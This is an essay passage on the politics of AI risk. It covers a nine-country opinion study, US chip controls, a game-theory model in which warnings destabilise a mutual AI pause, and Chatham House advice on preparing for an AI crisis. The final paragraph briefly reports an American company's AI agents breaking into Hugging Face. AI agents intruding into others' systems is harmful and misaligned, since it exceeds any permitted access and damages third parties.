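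People who are alarmed about AI do not always want less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, reports that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use. The researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting their data. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous may also think it is important, and may not want an adversary to have more of it. The study shows only an association, so it does not show whether warning people about AI would increase their support for its military use.

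In the Biden administration, worry about AI itself seems to have led to a policy aimed at China. According to Transformer, members of the administration grew worried after the release of ChatGPT that AGI might come soon and suddenly. Some of the people who shaped the chip controls came from circles that had studied dangers to humanity's survival. Jason Matheny, for example, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The administration concluded that the United States must reach AGI first and keep China from doing so.

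The model by Roussel and colleagues helps to explain how a warning can backfire. When two states are level, and luck and the danger of haste are as in the earlier example, a mutual pause is stable if 1 + *C* is at least 2.59 times *W*, where *C* is the harm from losing control and *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose that officials start with *C* at 1 and *W* at 0.7. Then 1 + *C* is 2, above the 1.81 needed, so a pause would hold. A warning then convinces them that AI will be far more powerful than they had thought. They raise *C* to 1.4, because losing control would be worse, and *W* to 1, because defeat would be worse too. Now 1 + *C* is 2.4, below the 2.59 needed, so the pause is no longer stable, even though the officials fear AI more than before.

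A crisis might persuade people whom warnings have not. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe that people often answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to the race with China. They expect little progress until a disaster makes inaction unacceptable, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety. They advise governments to prepare treaty drafts and crisis channels in advance, and to plan how to explain an AI disaster to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

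Such a crisis could go either way, depending on who is blamed. The Soviet Union owned the reactor at Chernobyl and its own people were the first victims, so the danger was hard to blame on an enemy. An AI system can do damage far from its developer, and investigators may need weeks to trace it. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI attacks even after an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.
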